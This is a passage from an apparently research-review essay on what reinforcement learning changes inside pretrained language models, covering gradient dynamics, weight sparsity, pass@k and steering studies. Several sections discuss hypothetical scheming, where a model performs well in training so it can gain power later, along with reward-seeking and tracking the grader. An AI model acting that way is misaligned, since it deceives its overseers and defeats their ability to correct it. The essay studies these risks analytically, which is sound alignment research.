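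The new circuit does grow. If the reward signal stayed constant, the circuit would contribute 1 to the score after 49 steps, while the pointer and planner would take 8. But the signal fades as the model improves. If the other action has a score of 0, the model picks the rewarded one with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the slope of average reward with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, which multiplies every slope in the example. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided, but only 0.007 when the score reaches 5. The model is then already right 99.3 per cent of the time, so growing the new circuit further would add almost no reward.

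Most models also have useful habits, so the example needs a heuristic. Add a term $k \cdot h$ to the score, where the heuristic has strength $h = 1$ and weight $k = 0.5$. The same step then has these effects:

| Part of the network | Before | Slopes | After one step | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer and existing planner, $g \cdot s$ | 0 × 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| New circuit, $a \cdot b$ | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.011 × 0.011 | 0.00002 |
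| Existing heuristic, $k \cdot h$ | 0.5 × 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.6 × 1.05 | 0.13 |

The heuristic accounts for about 57 per cent of the improvement and the planner for nearly all the rest. So gradient descent favours whatever already works, whether or not it is a planner. An existing planner easily beats one that would have to be built from scratch, but it can lose to a heuristic that already works well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from an AI safety group that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer dynamics".

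The example favors repointing because only one connection is missing. If the planner had to receive its new target through one weight and pass on its result through another, and both weights started at 0.01, each would have a slope of 0.01. Repointing would then start as slowly as building a planner from nothing. The argument therefore works best if pretraining has already made one of the two connections. This is plausible for the output connection in a language model, because the planner already influences which tokens the model predicts, and those tokens are also the model's actions. The example also assumes that the planner works equally well for the new target, which would be wrong if its skills depended on the old one.

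### The nearest goal

Joe Carlsmith asks whether training would produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. His "nearest max-reward goal" argument, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, uses a similar idea about which changes are easiest for training to make. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, which works on small batches.) The argument begins with a model that already understands how its developers train it, and whose goal earns good but not maximum reward. The model knows enough to work out what would score well, but has no reason to do so.

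Training then makes the easiest change to the model's goal, which for Carlsmith roughly means the change that raises reward most steeply. Many long-term goals would give the model a reason to score well, because good scores could protect the goal from further changes and help the model gain power to pursue it later. Because there are so many such goals, one of them is probably close to the model's current goal. So the easiest change might well turn the model into a schemer.

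Carlsmith tests this on an example from Hubinger, in which a model's goal is to collect gold coins during the current episode of training. If training removed the time limit, the goal would cover gold coins over all time, and the model would have a reason to scheme. This takes only a small edit to a sentence describing the goal, but gradient descent can't make a change just because the finished version would get more reward. It needs a series of tiny changes to the weights that each raise reward. A model whose goal gives slight weight to next year's coins may score no better than before, in which case training wouldn't push it further in that direction. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, though a suitable series of changes might still exist in a network with so many weights. It would be harder to find if training also had to build the ability to do the extra reasoning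 that scheming involves.

This objection is weaker against ordinary repointing. A planner could score plans for a program partly by how likely the programmer in the text would be to write it and partly by whether it would pass the tests. Shifting the balance by 1 per cent towards passing the tests would make success slightly more likely, so every small step could improve performance in training. The objection would still apply if the network could only switch from one whole target to another, because a small change to its parameters might then have no effect.

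Nearness doesn't obviously favour schemers either. By the time a model understands its training, reward has already been pushing it towards the intended goal. Carlsmith imagines a model that should collect gold coins but has learned to collect round gold things. Correcting that goal to gold coins looks at least as easy as making the model care about collecting round gold things over all time. A model pretrained on text also has a concept of each of these goals, so having a concept of one doesn't explain why training would connect the planner to it.

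### When rewards barely vary

A slope also requires the model's attempts to earn different rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for any one task:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) \rVert \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the output length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's raw token scores are to its weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible attempts. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the gradient is too, even if the average reward is very low.

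With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a $\sigma$ of about 0.032 and a $\sigma^{2/3}$ of about 0.1. For a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, $\sigma^{2/3}$ is 0.01. These numbers only set a ceiling on the gradient, which can be much smaller. In the toy example, the factor $p(1-p)$ is exactly $\sigma^2$, so it is about 0.001 for the first model and 0.000001 for the second. Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

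DeepSeek's method gets no signal when all 16 answers to a question fail. Sampling more answers would only give a better estimate of a slope that is almost flat, because the theorem applies to the exact average over every attempt the model could make.

Razin and colleagues then looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, old language models. Three datasets contained many tasks on which the pretrained model scored badly and almost always got about the same score. In one, NarrativeQA, the model was supposed to answer questions about a passage but often just continued the passage. Across these tasks, how much the rewards varied at the start had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the average reward. For fine-tuning on demonstrations, the correlation was only 0.05, because demonstrations can teach an answer the model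 would almost never have produced itself.

On some datasets, fine-tuning beforehand on demonstrations for 1 per cent of the tasks was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after demonstrations for all of them. Higher learning rates and other standard ways of encouraging variety did not solve the problem.

Outcome reward can therefore start to redirect a planner only through behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. If a new target would lead to plans that the model almost never tries, training can't reinforce those plans, even if they would get more reward. At the start, most of the variety in the model's behaviour comes from habits and characters learned in pretraining, so these have an early advantage over an unfamiliar target. Developers who show the model demonstrations, such as a few thousand records of an agent planning its work,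 may also supply behaviour that outcome reward then strengthens.

As in the mazes where every door is red, targets that lead to the same actions throughout training get the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the planner ends up with. That depends on the network's existing connections and other details of training.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when many solutions earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends to find one whose outputs are close to those of the starting model. They call this principle RL's Razor. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

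The researchers trained dozens of versions of the model for each task, some with reinforcement learning and some on demonstrations, and compared versions that did equally well on the new task. Those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their skill on unrelated tests, while those trained on demonstrations lost a good deal. How much a version forgot depended mainly on the KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's on the new task. The divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 per cent in a smaller experiment on classifying images of digits. In that experiment, training on demonstrations designed to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the original model's outputs therefore seems to protect old skills, whichever training method is used.

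Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own attempts and shifts probability among them. Suppose a model answers a question with one of three correct wordings, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives a wrong answer the other 40 per cent of the time. Any distribution over the three correct wordings earns full reward. The closest one drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct wordings in the same proportions, giving probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Its divergence from the starting model, measured as in the KL penalty earlier, is 0.51. A model that always used the third wording would earn the same reward at a divergence of 2.3. Training on demonstrations from someone who preferred that wording would push the model towards using it every time.

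The closest solution is what the starting model would produce if conditioned on being right. This fits the main alternative to repointing, in which the fine-tuned model is still a predictor and training has only narrowed what it predicts. But as with the KL penalty, a repointed planner with the same outputs would be just as close.

The experiments make one version of the repointing story less likely. Hubinger and colleagues imagined gradient descent cutting away everything about a predicted agent except its core optimisation process. If training also removed much of the predictor, we would expect broad forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues found very little. However, their tests covered abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, not the ability to predict a general or a poet. The Qwen model had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues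 add that they could not easily train large language models until improvement stopped, and a much longer run might move the model further from its starting point.

### Is an agent shorter to describe?

The argument so far has assumed high path dependence, in which a planner's head start lasts. *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, part of Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' work on predictors, also describes a route to an agent under low path dependence. This route relies on training generally favoring solutions with short descriptions.

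A predictor can read its condition from a prompt, but fine-tuning has to store the condition in the weights. A full description of the right sort of helpful assistant could be very long, covering its tone, when it refuses, and how it handles thousands of kinds of request. An agent with a simple goal wouldn't need to store all that. If good scores in training served its goal, it could work out what a helpful assistant would do for each request. Suppose that every extra bit in a solution's description halves the chance that training finds it. A condition that took 20 more bits to describe than the agent's goal would then be about a million times less likely to be found. An agent has much less of this advantage in pretraining, because prediction is already a simple aim.

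Under low path dependence, training would produce the agent whether or not pretraining had produced a planner, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on repointing being easy. It is a separate argument that fine-tuning creates agents, and evidence for it would not be evidence that a planner from pretraining had changed its target.

According to closely related counting arguments, training is fairly likely to give a model a goal that leads it to scheme, because many more goals would do that than would lead it to perform well for honest reasons. The same reasoning could be applied to a network's internal predictions. A capable network makes many predictions about the distant future, any of which might serve as a planner's target, and perhaps only a few that match reward almost perfectly. But the number of suitable goals doesn't determine how likely training is to reach each one. Similarly,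 most possible routes between two cities are absurdly long, and drivers hardly ever take them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) accepts that the variety of goals is a reason for concern, but warns that counting them can overlook how strongly training selects among them.

Carlsmith also doubts that description length settles much. An honest model and a schemer both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and what people value. The schemer can be simpler only in how its motivations point to one of those concepts, and the difference may be small. It also has to do extra reasoning, such as working out why good behaviour serves its goal and checking whether to keep it up. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the gain in simplicity. Any agent that has to infer from scratch what a helpful assistant would do has the same disadvantage, since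 a predictor could have the answer stored.

Some of that reasoning might not survive training. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, compares schemers with models that only seek whatever training selects for. A schemer needs an extra rule, to stop seeking high scores when they no longer serve its long-term goal. If the model never uses that rule during training, the machinery behind it might degrade, leaving a model that just seeks high scores.

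Description length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights give equally good behaviour. The paper proves that, in an idealised version of reinforcement learning, this coefficient governs which policies (ways of choosing actions) training prefers. The theory predicts that training starts with simple policies that have high regret, meaning their reward falls far short of the best possible, and moves to more complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, the researchers saw sharp falls in regret as the coefficient rose.

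If language models behave similarly, training will select a complicated solution whenever it earns enough extra reward. By this measure, a goal that takes three words to state isn't necessarily simple. A helpful assistant with a thousand particular habits might be easy to reach and hard to disturb in a network trained on millions of helpful answers, whereas "maximise gold coins" might need a very exact arrangement of weights. This is a conjecture about language models, and the experiment used a much simpler setting.

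### Varied tasks

In the toy example, an existing heuristic gained more from one step than the planner did, but there was only one task. Suppose the model trains on ten kinds of task, each with its own heuristic, and a single planner is useful for all of them. Each heuristic now affects the score in only a tenth of the training, so its average slopes are a tenth of what they were, while the pointer to the planner keeps its full slope because it helps on every task. One step then adds 0.1 to the score on each task through the planner, but only about 0.013 through that task's heuristic.

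This reversal requires one pointer to serve all ten tasks. If the planner needed a separate pointer for each kind of task, each pointer would also get a tenth of the training and the advantage would disappear. *Searching for Goals* gives reason to doubt that one pointer is enough, because the weights that redirected its game-playing agent seemed specific to particular goals.

*Physics of RL* works through a similar competition in more detail. It treats every attempt as one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about how to get reward, which the author calls reward-seeking, or relies on skills specific to the task. The mathematics resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful variant spreads through a population. In its simplest form, if $p$ is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, and $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the average rewards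 with and without it, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

If the difference in reward stays at 0.2, reward-seeking grows from 1 per cent of attempts to half of them in about 23 units of time. Starting from one attempt in a million, it takes about 69 units, only three times as long. But the equation treats attempts as a continuous quantity. A real training run of only 10,000 attempts would probably include no reward-seeking at that starting rate, so there would be nothing to reinforce.

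In the full model, skills improve with practice and partly carry over to other tasks. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking wins if it earns more reward at the start and local skills don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than they do. Adding more kinds of task helps whichever approach carries over better, which the author expects to be reward-seeking in most cases. Enough variety can make up for a very low starting share of reward-seeking. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practicing local skills doesn't improve attempts that involve reward-seeking.

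Commenters on the post raise another difficulty, which also applies to planners. Thinking about reward may be useless without the local skills needed to get it, and those skills take effort to learn, so training might gain more by improving them. A planner likewise can't repair a program without knowing a lot about code. Skills can also be general without involving any goal. Arithmetic, as one commenter points out, is useful in many kinds of task, but it isn't reward-seeking.

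*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

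Measurements of this kind could test the idea in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours widely useful strategies. If it does, that supports repointing to the extent that a general planner is one of those strategies. Developers now train models on mathematics, programming, search and many kinds of office work, so training should reinforce shortcuts that help with only one of them less than it once did. But the framework tracks traits, and different mechanisms can produce the same trait. A model might seek reward because training has aimed its planner at high scores, because it predicts a character who cares about scores, or because it has learned a broadly useful habit of checking what the grader rewards.

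Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about the grader became more common during a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites this finding. The paper's hypothesis is that reward-seeking grows as such training scales up, because tracking the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. The finding fits that hypothesis, but it comes from a single run, so it is not evidence about the effect of task variety. Testing that would take separate runs of similar length, some on many kinds of task and some on only a few.

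## What does reinforcement learning change inside a pretrained language model?

If reinforcement learning raises reward by giving an existing planner a new target, it should be able to change a model's behaviour a lot with only small changes to its weights, and it should mainly bring out abilities the model already had. Building a new planner would probably take larger weight changes, and might let the model solve problems that used to be far beyond it. Researchers have measured both the size of the weight changes and the abilities of the trained models. Their results can be evidence against a new planner, but they are much weaker evidence that an existing planner has a new target. Strengthening the model's habits, or making it predict a more careful character, would also take only small weight changes and rely on existing abilities.

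### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with the versions their developers had started from. The developers had used several algorithms, including DeepSeek's method and some that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of each model's weights unchanged, to within 0.00001. The figure was 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without demonstrations, even after about 8,000 training steps. Fine-tuning on demonstrations left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged.

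The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. The changes also had almost full rank, meaning that they altered each layer's output in nearly as many independent directions as its size allows. This would be unexpected if training had only rewritten a goal stored in one place, although a network could also spread its goal across many layers.

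In two cases, the researchers repeated the training but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. Every final weight matched its counterpart from the full training to within 0.0001. One of these models, with 7 billion weights, scored 72.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 per cent for the version trained in full.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that how many of a model's weights change in fine-tuning depends mainly on whose text the model learns from. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, with the ordinary next-token loss, left 91.2 per cent of its weights unchanged. When an algorithm that they class as reinforcement learning used text unlike the model's own, only about 7 per cent stayed the same. This agrees with RL's Razor, the principle that training on a model's own attempts keeps its outputs close to where they started. A small change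 is therefore not evidence that training has repointed the model at a new target, since a model that has only learned to repeat its better answers changes as little as the models trained on reward.

### Changes too small to register

Some weights that seem unchanged did receive updates, but rounding hid them. Training programs usually keep a precise copy of the weights and run the model on a copy rounded to a number format called bfloat16. This format can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same.

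If a weight is 0.02, for example, the smallest change that registers is about 0.00008. A typical step in these runs moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded copy would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same effect in a model with 30 billion weights, under five kinds of reinforcement learning, including training on agent tasks.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured released models with a test designed for this number format and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged. The two lowest figures came from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each step bigger, most of this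 sparsity disappeared.

The researchers argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. The precise copy keeps every small change, so a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction will eventually change in the rounded copy too. The starting model mostly determines which weights get such consistent pushes. Training changed many of the same weights in five versions of one model, even though the versions were trained on different data and with different algorithms. In one block of layers, the average overlap between two versions was about 0.58 for most kinds of weight, compared with about 0.43 by chance and 1 for complete overlap. When the researchers rotated parts of the network without changing its outputs, the overlap beyond chance disappeared.

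They also found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids changing the directions in which each layer's weights act most strongly, whereas training on demonstrations changes them. This fits the idea that reward leaves an existing planner largely intact, but reward would then leave the rest of the network's main machinery intact too. A new target should depend on what the training rewarded, but the location of the changes hardly depended on it. The same weights could still take on different values for different rewards, so they might encode a target, but a map of which weights changed would not reveal it.

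### How much can a reward teach?

Researchers can also limit the size of the change in advance and see how much a model still learns. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at the AI company did this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it with a fixed scaling factor $\gamma$:

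$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 change to it takes only 8,192 numbers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Rank-1 changes did as well as training all the weights. In a larger experiment with another model, low-rank and full training both produced longer reasoning in which the model backtracked and checked its work. So ordinary training may change a network in thousands of directions, but most of them seem unnecessary for the gain in reward.

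Thinking Machines expected this result because each reward carries little information. A demonstration can teach the model something at every token, but an attempt graded only as a success or failure gives about one bit. One of the mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards supplied about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards supplied at most about 5.3 million bits.

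One bit per attempt is an upper limit. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in each result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward provides, on average, at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits when it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Rewards can therefore show which of the things a model already does work well, but they can't describe a new method as a worked solution can. Training on them might still produce something complicated, just as the rules of chess fit on one page but the machinery for playing it well is much larger. The estimate makes it less likely that reward built a new planner, but doesn't rule it out.

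Limiting how many numbers are trained is a stricter constraint. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, invented a form of low-rank adaptation in which each trained number sets the strength of a fixed, randomly chosen pattern of changes to the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. With 13 numbers trained by reinforcement learning, the model solved 91 per cent of new problems of the same kind, compared with 83 per cent when the same 13 numbers were trained on demonstrations.

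The size of the gain is less certain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76 per cent, but a table in their paper lists it as 88.2 per cent, a figure taken from an earlier study. The table shows a clearer gain across six mathematics tests, where training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 per cent and full training raised it to 55.2 per cent.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. A new planner could not fit in that space, so whatever produced this improvement was almost entirely in the network already. This is the best evidence in these studies against the idea that reinforcement learning has to create new mechanisms.

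A change of style would fit into 26 bytes, as might a link between a planner and a target. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge it needed and training only had to change how it wrote, perhaps by making its answers longer. The random patterns make this more plausible, because they weren't chosen to connect a planner to anything, and it is easier to see how a random pattern could make a model write more than how it could form one exact connection. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

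Training also may not have needed to redirect the model's search much, because a mathematics question already makes the correct answer the target, even before any training on reward. The model could get better at finding that answer without any change in its own aims. The Craftax weight transplants were more informative about redirection because the new rewards were for different things, such as hunting cows.

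### Counting attempts with pass@k

The other kind of evidence concerns what a model can do after training that it couldn't do before. A single attempt at each problem is a poor test of this, because a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts will usually fail. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

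$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a pretrained model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A much more often but no longer uses the approach that occasionally worked on B.

| | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

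The trained model is nearly three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, an improvement a user would notice. But with 128 attempts at each of the two problems, the untrained model will usually solve both, while the trained model will never solve more than one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, before and after training on outcome reward. They made the same comparison for models trained on programming and on questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models, which had not had this training, solved more when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about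 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school problems, the untrained model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a program has to pass every test. For two contest problems, the researchers then measured how likely the untrained model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that the probability was already quite high.

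Neither making the trained model's output more random nor switching between six reinforcement learning algorithms closed the gap. Training on demonstrations from a stronger model raised pass@k at every value of $k$, so the measure can detect new abilities when training adds them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models this way, gives a similar result on a smaller scale. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. An early test on a small sample had suggested a much larger gain.

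This narrowing is easy to explain if the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, since conditioning a predictor on success makes its most likely good answers more likely and its rare ones rarer. It also fits the view that fine-tuning redirected an internal planner, which then settled on the approaches that usually worked. But it counts against the stronger claim that pretraining had already produced a planner much more capable than its imitations of people ever showed. Redirecting such a planner toward correct answers should have produced solutions that the model almost never wrote before fine-tuning.

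### Where do the gains come from?

Every such test also limits the length of an answer, so a model can improve just by finishing in time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others. The study compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the versions from before their training on outcome reward. It divided each change in pass@1 on physics and mathematics problems into three parts:

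- Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers before the limit.
- Reliability is the change in how often completed answers are correct.
- Reach is the gain from problems where the starting model completed eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the loss from problems where the opposite happened.

When the token limit was tight, the trained models differed from the starting models mostly in how often they finished. The study selected problems on which the trained models were more likely to finish within 4,000 tokens and also scored better. Within that limit, the trained models got 68 per cent of these problems right, compared with 44 per cent for the starting models. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80 per cent right.

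When the starting model had enough room to finish its answers, training mainly improved reliability. Sixteen of the 20 models started from versions that nearly always finished within the length limit used in training. On physics, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 points from finishing. The gain from reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five held up as real differences after more attempts and a closer reading.

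The study then looked for the decisive steps in the trained model's correct answers. On problems that the starting model sometimes solved, a language model compared two unlabeled answers, a correct one from the trained model and a wrong one from the starting model. It found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in other attempts by the starting model. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a wrong attempt but had not carried it through.

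The model might carry a correct step through to the end because an internal planner now aims at the right answer instead of what a typical student would write. It might also do so because it is playing a more careful character, or because it has learned a habit of finishing calculations. The evidence supports only Yang's description, that the model uses existing steps more reliably.

### The case for new abilities

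ProRL's developers, by contrast, reported that very long training on varied tasks let their model solve problems that the original could not. Yang tested a later version of their model. On physics, at the 8,000-token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing its answers. Across the 20 models, longer training also had little relation to reach. But Yang tested only physics and mathematics, so the claim may still hold for the code and logic puzzles that ProRL's training included. All 20 models had also started from versions that already wrote long reasoning, and 18 of them had no more than about 7 billion weights. Commercial developers train much larger models, so a reach close to zero here is weak evidence about theirs.

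In theory, new abilities should be hard to get from reward alone. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, any method that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the starting model. For example, if a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will produce a correct proof about once in a million attempts, so almost every attempt will get no reward.

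Training on easier problems can get around this. Suppose five-step proofs use the same kinds of step. The model solves those once in 32 attempts, so training has successes to reinforce. If this raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the 20-step proof about 12 per cent of the time. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this with a task that the model at first could not solve at all, and adding easier versions to the training let the model learn the hard one.

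That is a new ability by the pass@k standard, but the model in the example could already do every step and only became able to do 20 of them in a row. Part of the dispute is about whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability. Settling that wouldn't show whether training had repointed a planner, because a planner with a new target could combine old steps in new ways, and so could a set of habits that had each become more reliable.

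Developers can also prepare a model for problems it never solves on its own. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that combines a model's own reasoning with expert solutions and fine-tunes the model on the result before reinforcement learning begins. The expert solutions supply steps that the model might never have tried. If a model trained this way plans better, part of the improvement comes from those solutions rather than from abilities it acquired in pretraining.

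### Knowing when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of training without changing the original model's weights. They studied nine pairs of models, each an original model and a version of it trained to reason at length. Four of the trained models had learned from outcome reward alone, four had learned from a stronger model's demonstrations, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had learned from demonstrations and then from reward.

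The researchers sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they found a vector that made the original model write that kind of sentence when added to its activity. They then ran the two models side by side, with the original model writing the answer. They intervened only when the two models would have chosen different next tokens. In those cases, they used the trained model's activity to identify the kind of step that was due and added the matching vector to the original model.

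The table shows percentage scores on 500 contest mathematics problems for three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. "Combined" is the original model with the added vectors.

| Trained model | How it was trained | Original | Combined | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Outcome reward | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Demonstrations | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Demonstrations, then outcome reward | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

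Across three sets of problems, the combined models closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the original and trained models for the four models trained on reward alone, but only 11 per cent for those trained on demonstrations. In the reward-trained pairs, the researchers needed to steer only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. Adding a vector for a randomly chosen kind of step closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two pairs they tested, and random vectors made the original model worse.

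Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while demonstrations can teach it new ones. This supports part of premise 3 by suggesting that better control of existing mechanisms raises reward more easily than building new ones. But the evidence comes mostly from mathematics. QwQ-32B also gained about as little from the method as the larger models trained on demonstrations alone, which matters because many developers now use both kinds of training.

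The researchers also did not examine how the trained model chose the next kind of step at each disagreement, which is the most important part to explain. If training had given a planner a new target, the target would be somewhere in the computation that makes this choice. A planner aiming at the right answer would check its work when a mistake seemed likely. But a model with a simple habit of checking after every long calculation might check at nearly the same points, and so might a model predicting what a careful mathematician would write.

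Researchers could test whether a model has an aim by changing its task. For example, they could ask it for a proof that contains a convincing mistake. If the model then checked whether the mistake was well hidden, its checking would depend on what it was trying to achieve, which a fixed habit would not explain. The test wouldn't show that the model had a lasting aim, because the aim would come from the prompt.

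### Reward during pretraining

All these comparisons assume that a model first learns to predict and only later learns from reward. Some researchers now combine the two. In RLP, a method that researchers at NVIDIA proposed in 2025, a model reads ordinary text and writes some reasoning before it predicts the next token. Its reward is the amount by which the reasoning improves the prediction:

$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

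The text shows which token came next, so no verifier has to check an answer. Almost any document can therefore provide rewards, even one without a task.

The model is still trained to predict fixed text, so influencing the world doesn't increase its reward. But it can now generate several lines of reasoning about a document, and reward reinforces the ones that improve its prediction. This could make a general planner more likely to develop, and that planner would already have been trained toward the single target of better prediction across every kind of text.

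Later fine-tuning might then be easier, because a reward would already control the planner, or harder, if the planner's skills had become specialised for prediction. In either case, a comparison like that of Yue and colleagues would no longer show everything learned from reward, because the "untrained" model would already have learned from rewards of its own.

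## Could training select a character instead of redirecting a search?

A model that repairs programs better after training on reward may have a planner that now aims at working programs. It could also be predicting a better programmer, or have hundreds of slightly stronger programming habits. The experiments on weights and abilities can't show which of these three explanations is right. The explanations differ more in what they predict about the model's behaviour outside its training tasks. The most useful evidence about that behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers taught models one narrow kind of bad behaviour and found that the models then behaved badly in many other situations.

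### A predictor with a condition built in

Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leaves the model a predictor and only narrows what it predicts, as a prompt does, but permanently. One commenter in an online debate described this kind of fine-tuning as "etching a precondition into the predictor" and thought it would be easy, because a network that predicts text already has plenty of machinery for conditioning.

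The hypothesis has some mathematical support. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with the KL penalty described earlier, which subtracts $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the pretrained model. The model that does best under this penalty gives each text $y$ the probability

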